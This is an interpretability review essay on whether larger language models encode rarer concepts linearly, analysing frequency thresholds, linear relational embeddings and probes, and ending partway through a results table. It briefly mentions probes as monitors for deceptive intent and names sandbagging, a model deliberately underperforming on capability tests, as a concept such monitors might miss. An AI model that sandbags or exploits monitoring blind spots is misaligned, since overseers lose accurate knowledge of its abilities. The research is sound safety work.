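# Whether larger language models form linear representations of rarer concepts

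## Linear representations, training frequency and model size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, and these numbers encode many properties of the text in a simple form. For instance, one fixed direction may indicate whether a passage is in French, and one matrix may convert the numbers for a country into those for its capital. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, call this a linear representation. Some of the tools that need the least computation to monitor and adjust AI systems depend on it.

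Models do not represent everything linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) traced part of the difference to the training text. In the three models they tested, a factual relation reliably took linear form once its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough, between 1,000 and 4,000 times on average depending on the model. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences. If its size is the reason, larger models should form linear representations of rarer concepts. Some rare concepts matter for safety, such as sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities.

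### Activations and directions

The numbers a layer produces for a token are its activations, and together they form an activation vector. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but a three-entry example shows how to read a concept from one. In this example, the direction for "this text is in French" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The reading is the dot product of the activation vector and this direction, which multiplies the two entry by entry and adds the results. A French sentence with activations (2, 1, 1.5) gives 1.2 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.4, and an English one with activations (0.5, 3, −0.5) gives 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1, so a cut-off at 1 separates them. The English sentence's large middle entry doesn't affect the reading because the French direction has a zero there, and that entry may represent something else. A real activation vector has readings along thousands of directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators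 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains with the example of a "furriness" direction that cats tend to activate.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store high-level concepts linearly. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" roughly equals that between "king" and "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation, in their strict sense, means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the text. Linear accessibility means that the dot product of the activation vector with some probe vector gives a feature's strength to within a small error.

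The vector that stores a feature and the vector that best reads it can differ. Suppose recipes lie along (0, 0.8, 0.6). An English recipe two units along that direction has activations (0, 1.6, 1.2), and its dot product with the French direction is 0.96, close to the 1 that one unit of French gives. Taking the dot product with (5/3, 0, 0) instead gives 0 for the recipe and still gives 1 for each unit of French.

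A layer can give each feature its own perpendicular direction only if it has at least as many dimensions as features. Models seem to have more features than dimensions, and they handle this through superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Some directions then have to overlap, so a reading along one of them picks up traces of others, which is called interference.

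For facts, the definition of a linear representation is slightly broader and includes any encoding that a direction or an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) captures well. Every country has its own capital, so no single direction can represent "capital of", but an affine map may closely approximate the step from the subject's vector (the country) to the object's (its capital). Merullo and colleagues fitted maps of this kind, called linear relational embeddings.

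### Linear probes and steering vectors

To estimate the direction for French, researchers label a set of texts as French or not, record the model's activations on each, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. This classifier is called a linear probe, and its weights are the estimated direction. Researchers first used probes to find out which information a network holds at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors, which detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that process the text. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway.

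A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make many properties linearly readable. A low score does not prove that the concept is missing. Shi and colleagues' smallest example puts two features on a single axis, one as +1 and the other as −1, with each feature present only rarely. A decoder that reads the positive and negative sides separately recovers both almost perfectly, and fails only when the two occur together and cancel. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either, so a linear probe would do badly on features that the network has stored.

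Steering adds a direction to a model's activations instead of using it to read them. Adding twice the French direction to the English sentence's activations turns (0.5, 3, −0.5) into (1.7, 3, 1.1), and the reading on that direction goes from −0.1 to 1.9. If later layers use the direction, the model should behave more as if the text were French. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes steering in Google's Gemma3-27B, whose activation vectors have 5,376 entries. To make a concept's steering vector, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracted the average activations for 100 unrelated common nouns. For most of the experiments, they added four times this vector at layer 37 while the model was running. They built vectors for 500 concepts. The mean cosine similarity between pairs was 0.03, which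 is nearly a right angle, but the similarities varied widely and many pairs overlapped.

### Why most concepts are rare

People write about a few things often and most things rarely. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The frequency of concepts seems to fall faster. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank to the power 1.23. The table shows the counts expected at lower ranks under each rule, starting from the count of "the" in the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English.

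| Rank | Actual count, Brown Corpus | Count if frequency falls as 1/rank | Count if it falls as 1/rank^1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("the") | 69,971 | 69,971 | 69,971 |
| 2 ("of") | 36,411 | 34,986 | 29,800 |
| 3 ("and") | 28,852 | 23,324 | 18,100 |
| 100 | – | 700 | 243 |
| 1,000 | – | 70 | 14 |
| 10,000 | – | 7 | less than 1 |

These are rough approximations. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and the most successful version fitted only a little over 40% of them by a standard statistical test. The exponent for concepts also varies, and Smith and colleagues found values from about 1 for broad fields up to 3 or 4 for niche topics. Why the pattern arises is still disputed. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, reproduced it in a computational model,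 but only by combining the large differences in size between word classes (English has few articles and very many nouns) with differences in how specific words' meanings are.

The long tail does not depend on the exact exponent, and it makes the frequency threshold important. If a model needs some minimum exposure to a concept, every concept below a certain rank falls short. Halving the threshold doubles the number of concepts above it when the exponent is 1, and multiplies it by about 1.76 when the exponent is 1.23. Even a modest drop in the threshold would therefore add many concepts.

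### What "larger" can mean

A larger model usually means one with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But models with more parameters also tend to have wider layers and to be trained on more text, and either of those, rather than the parameter count, could shift the training frequency at which linear representations form.

Width, the number of entries in the activation vector, grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Smith and colleagues cite a measurement across several model families in which parameters rise as width to the power 2.52, so a model with ten times the parameters has only about 2.5 times the width. In OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the 1-billion-parameter model has width 2,048 and the 7-billion-parameter model has width 4,096, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). A model with more parameters can also have a smaller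 width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 8.2 billion parameters and width 4,096, the other with 30.5 billion parameters and width 2,048. The second is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.4 billion of its parameters on any one token, so it is larger by total parameters but smaller by width and by parameters used per token.

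The research group Epoch AI estimates that language training datasets grow 3.7-fold a year and that the largest models now use tens of trillions of words. Earlier scaling research found that increasing text and parameters together makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, but developers do not keep to a fixed ratio. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2-72B had 96 training tokens per parameter and Nemotron-4 340B had 26. Nemotron-4 340B has nearly five times as many parameters but was trained on less than a third more text.

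A concept's frequency can be an absolute count or a share of the text, and the same share gives a higher count in a model trained on more text. The models of the Pythia suite had about 300 billion training tokens and Olmo 3 7B had 5.9 trillion, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model would therefore meet a concept that appears once in every billion tokens about 300 times, and Olmo 3 7B would meet it about 5,900 times. If a linear representation required 1,000 appearances, only Olmo 3 7B would have enough, although the two models have nearly the same number of parameters. Comparing models from different developers therefore mixes up the effects of capacity and exposure. *Pythia* (2023) introduced its suite partly to avoid such problems. Its models span several orders of magnitude in size but all train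 on the same data in the same order, so differences between them cannot come from how often a concept appeared.

### The question and the argument that depends on it

The threshold is how often a concept must occur in the training text before a model of a given size reliably encodes it linearly. Any fall in this threshold as models grow can be written as a power law, with the threshold proportional to model size to the power −b. If b is 0, size has no effect. If b is 0.5, a model with a hundred times the parameters has a threshold a tenth as high, and with a Zipf exponent of 1.23, about 6.5 times as many concepts would meet it. The threshold must be defined as either a count or a share of the training text, because a constant count becomes a smaller share as the text grows. Larger models trained on more text could therefore encode rarer concepts linearly even if the number of parameters had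 no effect.

Hopes for safety rest on a longer chain of reasoning:

1. A model reliably encodes a concept linearly once it has had enough exposure to it in training, and often fails to with less.
2. The exposure needed falls as models grow.
3. What holds for facts also holds for abstract concepts, including ones like sandbagging.
4. When a model encodes a concept linearly, probes detect it and steering vectors change it reliably.
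5. So larger models have fewer blind spots, meaning rare safety-relevant concepts that probes miss and steering vectors fail to move.

The first premise has direct support for facts. Merullo and colleagues found that linear encodings form consistently above the frequency threshold, "but not exclusively" there. If small models already have many linear encodings below the threshold, larger models have fewer left to add.

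*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studies Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into a dictionary of candidate features. It reports a rough threshold frequency above which a concept is likely to have a feature in the dictionary. The threshold is similar across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and lower for larger autoencoders. Because only the autoencoders grew and the language model stayed the same, the result concerns which concepts the autoencoders miss and doesn't support the second premise.

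The third premise goes well beyond the evidence. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts because these are much easier to count. Language models associate the job of pilot with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris", so it is hard to say which sentences to count. The premise gets some support from work described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), where linear probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in training. This shows that abstract concepts can be linear, but not how much text they need.

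On the fourth premise, a model can encode a concept well even when our estimate of that encoding is poor. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about steering gave way to evidence that it works unevenly and that success often depends more on the dataset used to compute the steering vector than on the model. This is particularly a problem for rare concepts, because good examples of them may be hard to collect, however well the model encodes them.

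## How the co-occurrence threshold was measured

Merullo and colleagues needed a measure of linearity and a count of co-occurrences to find how often a subject and an object must appear together before a relation becomes linear. They adapted the measure from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), in which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues fitted an affine map to each of 47 relations. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects.

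### Fitting the map

The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" expresses the relation "plays the instrument". By the middle layers, the activation vector at the last token of the name, s, already encodes much of the model's information about Miles Davis. The remaining layers produce another vector, o, at the last token of the prompt, and the model predicts the next word, "trumpet", from o. F stands for all the computation between the two vectors, so o = F(s) for this prompt.

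F is far from linear, but a smooth function is nearly straight close to any given point. A first-order approximation uses this. Around an example subject with vector s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

The matrix W is the Jacobian of F at s₀. Each entry of W measures how much one entry of o changes when one entry of s changes slightly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, both vectors have 4,096 entries, so W has more than 16 million entries.

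An approximation built around one musician may fail for musicians whose vectors are very different, so Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for eight examples and averaged them. Each example's prompt began with the other seven examples and their answers, so that the model was more likely to name an instrument. The method involves no training because W and b come directly from the model's computation.

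The averaged W turned out to be too small. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard size, and the Jacobian then gives a better estimate of the direction of a change than of its amount. When Hernandez and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes between pairs of subjects, the actual change was about 2.5 times the prediction for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for countries' capitals. They corrected for this by multiplying W by a constant, β, so the final linear relational embedding (LRE) is

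LRE(s) = βWs + b.

For GPT-J they set β to 2.25, which raised the share of answers that matched the model's, averaged over relations, from 0.43 to 0.59.

In an invented example with one number per vector, the model answers "guitar" when o is positive and "trumpet" when it is negative. One guitarist has s = 1 and o = 1.0, and the slope there is 0.4, so the offset is 1.0 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. Another has s = 3 and o = 1.6, with a slope of 0.2, so the offset is 1.6 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. Averaging the slopes and offsets gives W = 0.3 and b = 0.8. Miles Davis has s = −2. Without β, the map gives 0.3 × (−2) + 0.8 = 0.2, which means "guitar". With β = 2.25, it gives 0.675 × (−2) + 0.8 = −0.55, which means "trumpet". Because both averaged subjects were guitarists, the offset pushes the result towards "guitar" for every subject, and β gives more weight to the part that depends on the subject.

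### Scoring the map

Faithfulness is how often the map's top answer matches the model's on subjects outside the eight examples, whether or not the model's answer is true. For instruments in GPT-J, faithfulness was 0.59.

A map can score above zero on faithfulness without using the subject. With β set to 0, the map gives the same output for every subject, yet its average faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.17, presumably because many subjects share an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) similarly warns that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the map both keep producing a relation's default token. Models often do this early in training, so Merullo and colleagues preferred the other score, causality.

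To measure causality, researchers run the map backwards. They look for the change in the Miles Davis vector that would make the model answer "guitar". If o′ is the output vector for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, the change is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Hernandez and colleagues add Δs to s, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes as intended. In the invented example, suppose o is −0.8 for Miles Davis, and Cat Stevens has s = 2 and o′ = 1.3. The change is 2.1 / 0.3 = 7, which moves Miles Davis from −2 to 5, well into the range for guitar. A change of 4 would have been enough to reach Cat Stevens. The edit overshoots because W is too small, and they left β out of this formula because larger edits worked better. With real vectors, they also inverted only the strongest directions of W (198 of them for instruments), because the weak ones add mostly noise. After one such edit, GPT-J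 continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

The two scores can differ a great deal for the same relation, as these results for GPT-J from Hernandez and colleagues show.

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
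| Musician's instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Of the 26 factual relations in that dataset, nine had causality above 0.9 in GPT-J and only one had faithfulness above 0.9. A threshold based on faithfulness could therefore be far higher than one based on causality, or might not exist for these relations.

Both scores also check only the first token of an answer. The dataset's 69 universities have 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, because many of their names start with "University". A map that produces "University" for everyone will often count as correct.

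Merullo and colleagues changed the method by choosing β separately for each relation and picking the layer that gave the highest causality. They also fitted maps on examples that the model got wrong. This worked about as well as using correct ones, and it let them use the same eight examples for every model and every stage of training. Their main causality score is a softer variant, and they separately recorded how often the intended answer became the model's top prediction.

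### Counting co-occurrences

Merullo and colleagues took 25 factual relations from the same dataset, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They excluded one relation, the continent a landmark is on, from the analysis because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. They fitted maps for the other 24 in GPT-J and in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The OLMo models were a good choice because their training dataset, Dolma, is public, and so are the tools for rebuilding the batches in which the models processed it. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program to search all of the roughly 2 trillion tokens for their terms, which took about a day on 900 processors. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, even if the text did not state the fact connecting them. For example, a passage about a concert where Miles Davis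 performed and someone else played the trumpet would count. Earlier research had found that co-occurrence is still a fairly accurate proxy for how often a text states the fact.

GPT-J's training batches were not available, so the researchers used an existing search tool to count co-occurrences within whole documents in its training dataset, the Pile. Documents are often longer than training sequences, which inflates the counts slightly. When the researchers applied both methods to OLMo, the two sets of counts correlated at 0.99.

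Searching for names causes other errors. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the team may refer to it only as "the Bills". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this by labelling each mention in English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing it refers to. Searches on these labels found more correct passages than name searches did for 66% to 80% of the 1,000 entities tested. As the number of results grew, the share of correct ones fell to 84% for searches on an exact name but stayed above 97% for searches on the labels. Counts based on names, and any threshold derived from them, are therefore approximate.

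For each OLMo model, Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The first had been trained on 41 billion tokens and the last on 2 trillion. At each checkpoint, they fitted a map for every relation and compared the map's causality with the average number of co-occurrences up to that point.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 with the frequency of the object alone, so how often "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appear together matters more than how common either is. Merullo and colleagues considered a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9, and they defined a model's threshold as the co-occurrence count above which mean causality exceeds that level.

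The checkpoints suggest that, within one model, the absolute number of co-occurrences matters rather than their share of the text. In OLMo-7B the threshold is about 2,000 co-occurrences. To reach it within 41 billion tokens, a pair has to appear about once in every 20 million tokens. Over 2 trillion tokens, once in a billion is enough. Relations above the threshold had high causality at both early and late checkpoints, even though the share needed to reach it fell about fiftyfold in between. The eight checkpoints all follow the same 24 relations, so they provide weaker evidence than eight independent tests would.

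### What kind of threshold it is

The threshold applies to the average co-occurrence count of a whole relation, and a few common pairs can dominate that average. If nine countries each appear with their capitals 100 times and a tenth country does so 19,100 times, the average is 2,000, which reaches OLMo-7B's threshold even though nine of the ten facts are rare. The threshold therefore doesn't show how often a single fact must appear. The common pairs may also help the model encode the rare ones linearly, because one map has to work for every pair in the relation.

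It also matters whether the threshold is sufficient or necessary for a linear representation. Relations above a sufficient threshold are linear and those below it may be too, whereas no relation below a necessary threshold is linear. Merullo and colleagues are inconsistent about this. The words "but not exclusively" in their abstract mean that the threshold is only sufficient. They make the same claim in their poster, *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations* (2025), where they find that a relation has linear structure "if" it is common enough. But in the paper's conclusion they write that frequencies below the threshold "will not yield LREs", which would make it necessary.

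The definition supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence above the threshold is sufficient for a linear representation. It sets the threshold by the average causality of the relations above it and puts no limit on the causality of those below. Even "sufficient" is a little strong, since a single relation above the threshold can have a causality below 0.9 while the average stays above 0.9. For a concept below the threshold, the safest conclusion is that we don't know whether the model represents it linearly.

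The correlation also does not show that frequency causes linearity. A direct test would require training models on text altered so that some facts appear more or less often, which Merullo and colleagues could not afford. Instead, they tested how well the linearity scores predict frequency. They trained a statistical model on the scores from OLMo-7B and used it to predict how often terms appeared in GPT-J's training text. For objects, 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. The figure was 42% for predictions based on the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers, and 31% for always guessing the average.

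The results were weaker for co-occurrences, which define the threshold. Predictions from the scores had an accuracy of 76% on GPT-J, compared with 57% for guessing the average, but on OLMo the figures were 68% and 67%. This is partly because co-occurrence counts cluster around their average, so guessing the average is hard to beat. Some individual errors were large. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the prediction was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

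The link with frequency was also weaker outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations in OLMo-7B, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.42.

### Whether frequency explains linearity

A newer study found a weaker link for facts as well. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, a later model from the same family, and compared the maps' faithfulness with counts from the model's training text. The table shows their correlations alongside the earlier ones.

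| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
| Relations | 24 | 28 |
| Score for linearity | Causality | Faithfulness |
| Co-occurrence counted within | A training sequence | A document |
| Type of correlation | Pearson | Spearman |
| Correlation with co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with subject frequency | 0.66 | 0.14 |
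| Correlation with object frequency | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The two studies' measurements differ in almost every way, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.46 doesn't mean that the newer study refutes the older one. One used Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and the other used Spearman's, which considers only their order. The studies also tested different relations. Rohweder and colleagues included what a first name suggests about someone's religion or birthplace, which few texts state outright.

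The choice of score may matter most. Hernandez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between faithfulness and causality across relations in GPT-J, but only after tuning the maps for causality. In the measurements that Merullo and colleagues used to predict frequency, the correlation between the two scores was 0.28 in OLMo-7B and 0.16 in GPT-J. Frequency could therefore predict one score well and the other poorly.

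Rohweder and colleagues also found that a measure they call the entity lens predicts faithfulness better than frequency does. It estimates what a model is ready to output about a subject before it gets a particular question. For Russia, they run the prompt "Russia is known for" and take the activation vector for "Russia" at a middle layer. They do the same for a set of other countries and compute the Jacobian from each of those countries' vectors to the final layer. They then subtract each country's vector from Russia's, multiply the difference by that country's Jacobian and average the results. The model's output layer turns this average into a ranking of its vocabulary, in which words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" rank high.

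The last step is to find the model's own answer to the relation, such as "Moscow" for the capital, in that ranking. In OLMo 3 7B, the answer's median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 5,000 for people's fathers. The maps' faithfulness was 0.88 for capitals and 0.07 for fathers. Across all 28 relations, the lens score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the lens uses no information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear largely because its answers are already prominent in the subjects' vectors.

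Frequency could still be the underlying cause. The answer "Moscow" may be prominent in the vector for Russia because the two appear together so often. We should also expect the lens to do better than a word count because, like the maps, it uses Jacobians from the same model, and it uses a layer that is often the best one for the maps.

The correlation of 0.74 is also the highest among the seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested. The same version of the lens had a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-J and 0.50 in Pythia 6.9B. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they put a line break before the prompt. With only 28 relations, small errors can also change the correlation a lot. In OLMo 3 7B, two relations with years as answers at first had perfect faithfulness only because the model and the map both produced a space before the year. If the researchers had not noticed this,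 the correlation would have been 0.42.

The number of possible answers also affects faithfulness. When there are only a few, a map can often produce the right one even if it isn't prominent in the subject's vector. This happened for landmarks and their continents, where faithfulness was 0.92, well above what the lens predicted. For fathers, mothers and chief executives, almost every subject has a different answer, so there are hundreds of possible answers, and faithfulness was lower than the lens predicted. Rohweder and colleagues measured this effect using the average number of subjects that share an answer. That average alone had a correlation of 0.36 with faithfulness, and controlling for it raised the lens's correlation with faithfulness slightly, to 0.76.

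When a relation has few possible answers, each is often a common word, such as a continent or a sport. A link between object frequency and linearity could therefore partly reflect the small number of possible answers, and the correlations in the table do not separate the two effects.

Comparing facts within a single relation avoids much of this problem, and Rohweder and colleagues report one such comparison. For another experiment, they needed countries whose capital is not their largest city, and where OLMo 3 7B can name both correctly. They found nine in the original dataset and added 13 that are rarer in text. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 7 of the original 9 countries but 5 of the 13 added ones, and the map for largest cities had the same success rates. Its mistakes on the added countries were often recognisable. It repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, and gave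 Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

Rarity is a plausible explanation, since the model knew all these facts and the type of answer was the same, but a gap between 7 of 9 and 5 of 13 is weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also chosen β partly by looking at seven of these 22 countries, and two of the added countries, Switzerland and Vietnam, are not obscure.

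They had collected the countries to find out what each part of a map contributes. When they combined the offset from the capital map with the matrix from the largest-city map, the result still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map. The offset alone produced none. The offset seems to determine the kind of answer, while the matrix extracts information about the country that is useful for both relations.

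Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by applying the map for each of the 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. They trained their maps on correct answers instead of deriving them from Jacobians. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several had a faithfulness above 0.7 on a different one. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a dish to its country both seem to extract a general property, the country something belongs to.

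If maps rely on such general properties, the co-occurrence count leaves out some relevant text. For example, a model may learn to encode Morocco's capital linearly partly from passages about Moroccan cities, food and politics that never mention Rabat.

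## What the comparison of three models shows about size

Merullo and colleagues measured a threshold in each of their three models, and the smallest model needed the most co-occurrences.

| Model | Nominal parameters | Training text | Co-occurrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | Dolma | 4,447 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | Dolma | 1,998 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | The Pile | 1,097 |

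These values come from a table in the main figure of Merullo and colleagues' paper. Their abstract swaps them, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. The table is probably right, because it lists an exact number beside each model's name, while the abstract relies on "respectively" to match the numbers to the models. Their poster reuses the figure, so it isn't an independent check.

The four digits make the thresholds look more precise than they are. The three values are e^7.0, e^7.6 and e^8.4, rounded to whole numbers. The researchers apparently read them off a natural-log scale in steps of 0.1 or 0.2, and rounding to those steps could by itself make each threshold wrong by up to about 10%.

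### The exponent these thresholds imply

Merullo and colleagues don't calculate a threshold exponent, but any two of their models imply one. If the threshold is proportional to size to the power −b, then

b = ln(threshold of smaller model / threshold of larger model) / ln(larger size / smaller size).

For the two OLMo models, this gives ln(4,447 / 1,998) / ln(7) = 0.80 / 1.95, or about 0.4. From OLMo-1B to GPT-J, it gives ln(4,447 / 1,097) / ln(6) = 1.40 / 1.79, or about 0.8. The apparent slip matters because the two results would be roughly 0.7 and 0.45 if the abstract were right and the table wrong.

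For a model a hundred times the size of OLMo-1B, an exponent of 0.4 gives a predicted threshold of about 670 co-occurrences, while an exponent of 0.8 gives about 120.

The remaining pair, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, doesn't fit a power law with a positive exponent. GPT-J is slightly smaller, yet its threshold is lower by a factor of 1.8. Within the OLMo family, a sevenfold increase in size lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.2. So something other than the number of parameters can change the threshold almost as much as that increase does.

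We can use the factor of 1.8 as a rough margin of error. If differences unrelated to model size also shifted the OLMo comparison by that factor, in either direction, the true effect of size would be a fall of between 1.2-fold and 4-fold, and b would be between 0.1 and 0.7. This range is probably too wide, because the two OLMo models are much more alike than OLMo-7B and GPT-J are.

When Merullo and colleagues present the thresholds, they call an effect of scale possible but write that "we cannot draw conclusions from only three models." In their introduction, they list the relation between model size and the development of linear representations as a finding without that warning, but their data support only the more cautious claim.

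### What else differs between the models

A training passage that states a fact probably teaches a model more than one that only contains the fact's two terms, but each adds one to the co-occurrence count. If the Pile has more passages that state facts than Dolma does, GPT-J's threshold would be lower for that reason alone.

The Pile is also several times smaller than Dolma, so GPT-J's threshold is lower than OLMo-7B's as a count but higher as a share of the training text. OLMo-7B's checkpoints suggested that the count matters rather than the share, but that result comes from a single corpus and may not hold between two corpora.

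GPT-J's counts are per document, while OLMo's are per training sequence. When the researchers applied both methods to OLMo, the slope of sequence counts against document counts was 0.94, so document counts are about 6% higher than sequence counts. Correcting for this would lower GPT-J's threshold to roughly 1,030 and slightly widen its gap with OLMo-7B, so the difference in counting method can't explain why GPT-J's threshold is lower.

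The two OLMo models come from different releases, 0424 for the 7B model and 0724 for the 1B model, so the effect of any change to the training recipe between releases would look like an effect of size. This is the most important weakness in the comparison, which is otherwise the cleanest of the three because both models trained on versions of Dolma and the researchers counted co-occurrences the same way for both.

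Each threshold depends on only 24 relations, whose average counts range from a handful to hundreds of thousands. Few of them can lie close to the point where mean causality passes 0.9, and a single relation can move that point a long way. Suppose five relations have average counts of 1,100, 1,500, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000, with causality scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.99. The mean of all five is above 0.9, so the threshold is 1,100 or lower. If the second relation's score drops to 0.60, the mean of all five falls to 0.89, and the mean exceeds 0.9 only for relations with counts of 2,000 or more. This one change nearly doubles the threshold, which is about the difference between GPT-J and OLMo-7B.

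GPT-J's threshold is the most exposed to this problem because it comes from the finished model alone. The OLMo thresholds use eight checkpoints per relation, which at least shows whether a score is stable during training.

A relation's score also depends on which eight examples the researchers use to fit its map. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the fit 24 times with different random examples. In GPT-J, the causality score was 0.90 for athletes' sports (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.55 for people's occupations (standard deviation 0.09). Merullo and colleagues fitted one map per relation in each model or checkpoint. They tested other choices of examples and found no significant difference, but a relation with a true score near the 0.9 threshold could still fall above or below it by chance.

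The comparison also used the layer with the highest causality for each relation. A model with more layers has more chances of a high score, which could slightly lower the thresholds of larger models even if their representations were no more linear.

Most of these problems add noise that could raise or lower the threshold. The fall in the threshold from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B is therefore weak evidence for an effect of model size, and its exact amount is close to meaningless.

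### Linearity in other models

Other researchers have compared linear representations across models without counting how often the facts appeared in training. Their results can show whether representations are more linear overall in larger models, but not whether the frequency threshold falls as models get larger.

Hernandez and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons, fitting maps in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, which come from different developers and were trained on different text. The relations that were most linear in one model tended to be the most linear in the others. The rank correlation of faithfulness across relations was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. But rank correlations don't measure the overall level of linearity, so they would not change if every relation became more linear by the same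 amount in a larger model.

Hernandez and colleagues also scored each model only on facts it could recall, and the larger models could recall many more. The dataset lists the mothers of 994 people. On average, GPT-2 XL named 84 of them correctly, GPT-J 183 and LLaMA-13B 614. For the chief executives of 298 companies, the figures were 15, 90 and 156. The additional facts are probably more obscure, which would make LLaMA-13B's test harder. It could therefore score the same as a smaller model even if it would do better on the same facts.

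Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, tested five models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, which allow a comparison within Meta's Llama 3 family. Their dataset covers 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them and their attributes. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the subject's activation vector to the vector that the model's output layer uses for the first token of the correct answer. They then measured how often the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary for subjects left out of the map's training data. The table shows the results at each model's best layer.

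| Category | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Companies | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Buildings | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Films | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Programming languages | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

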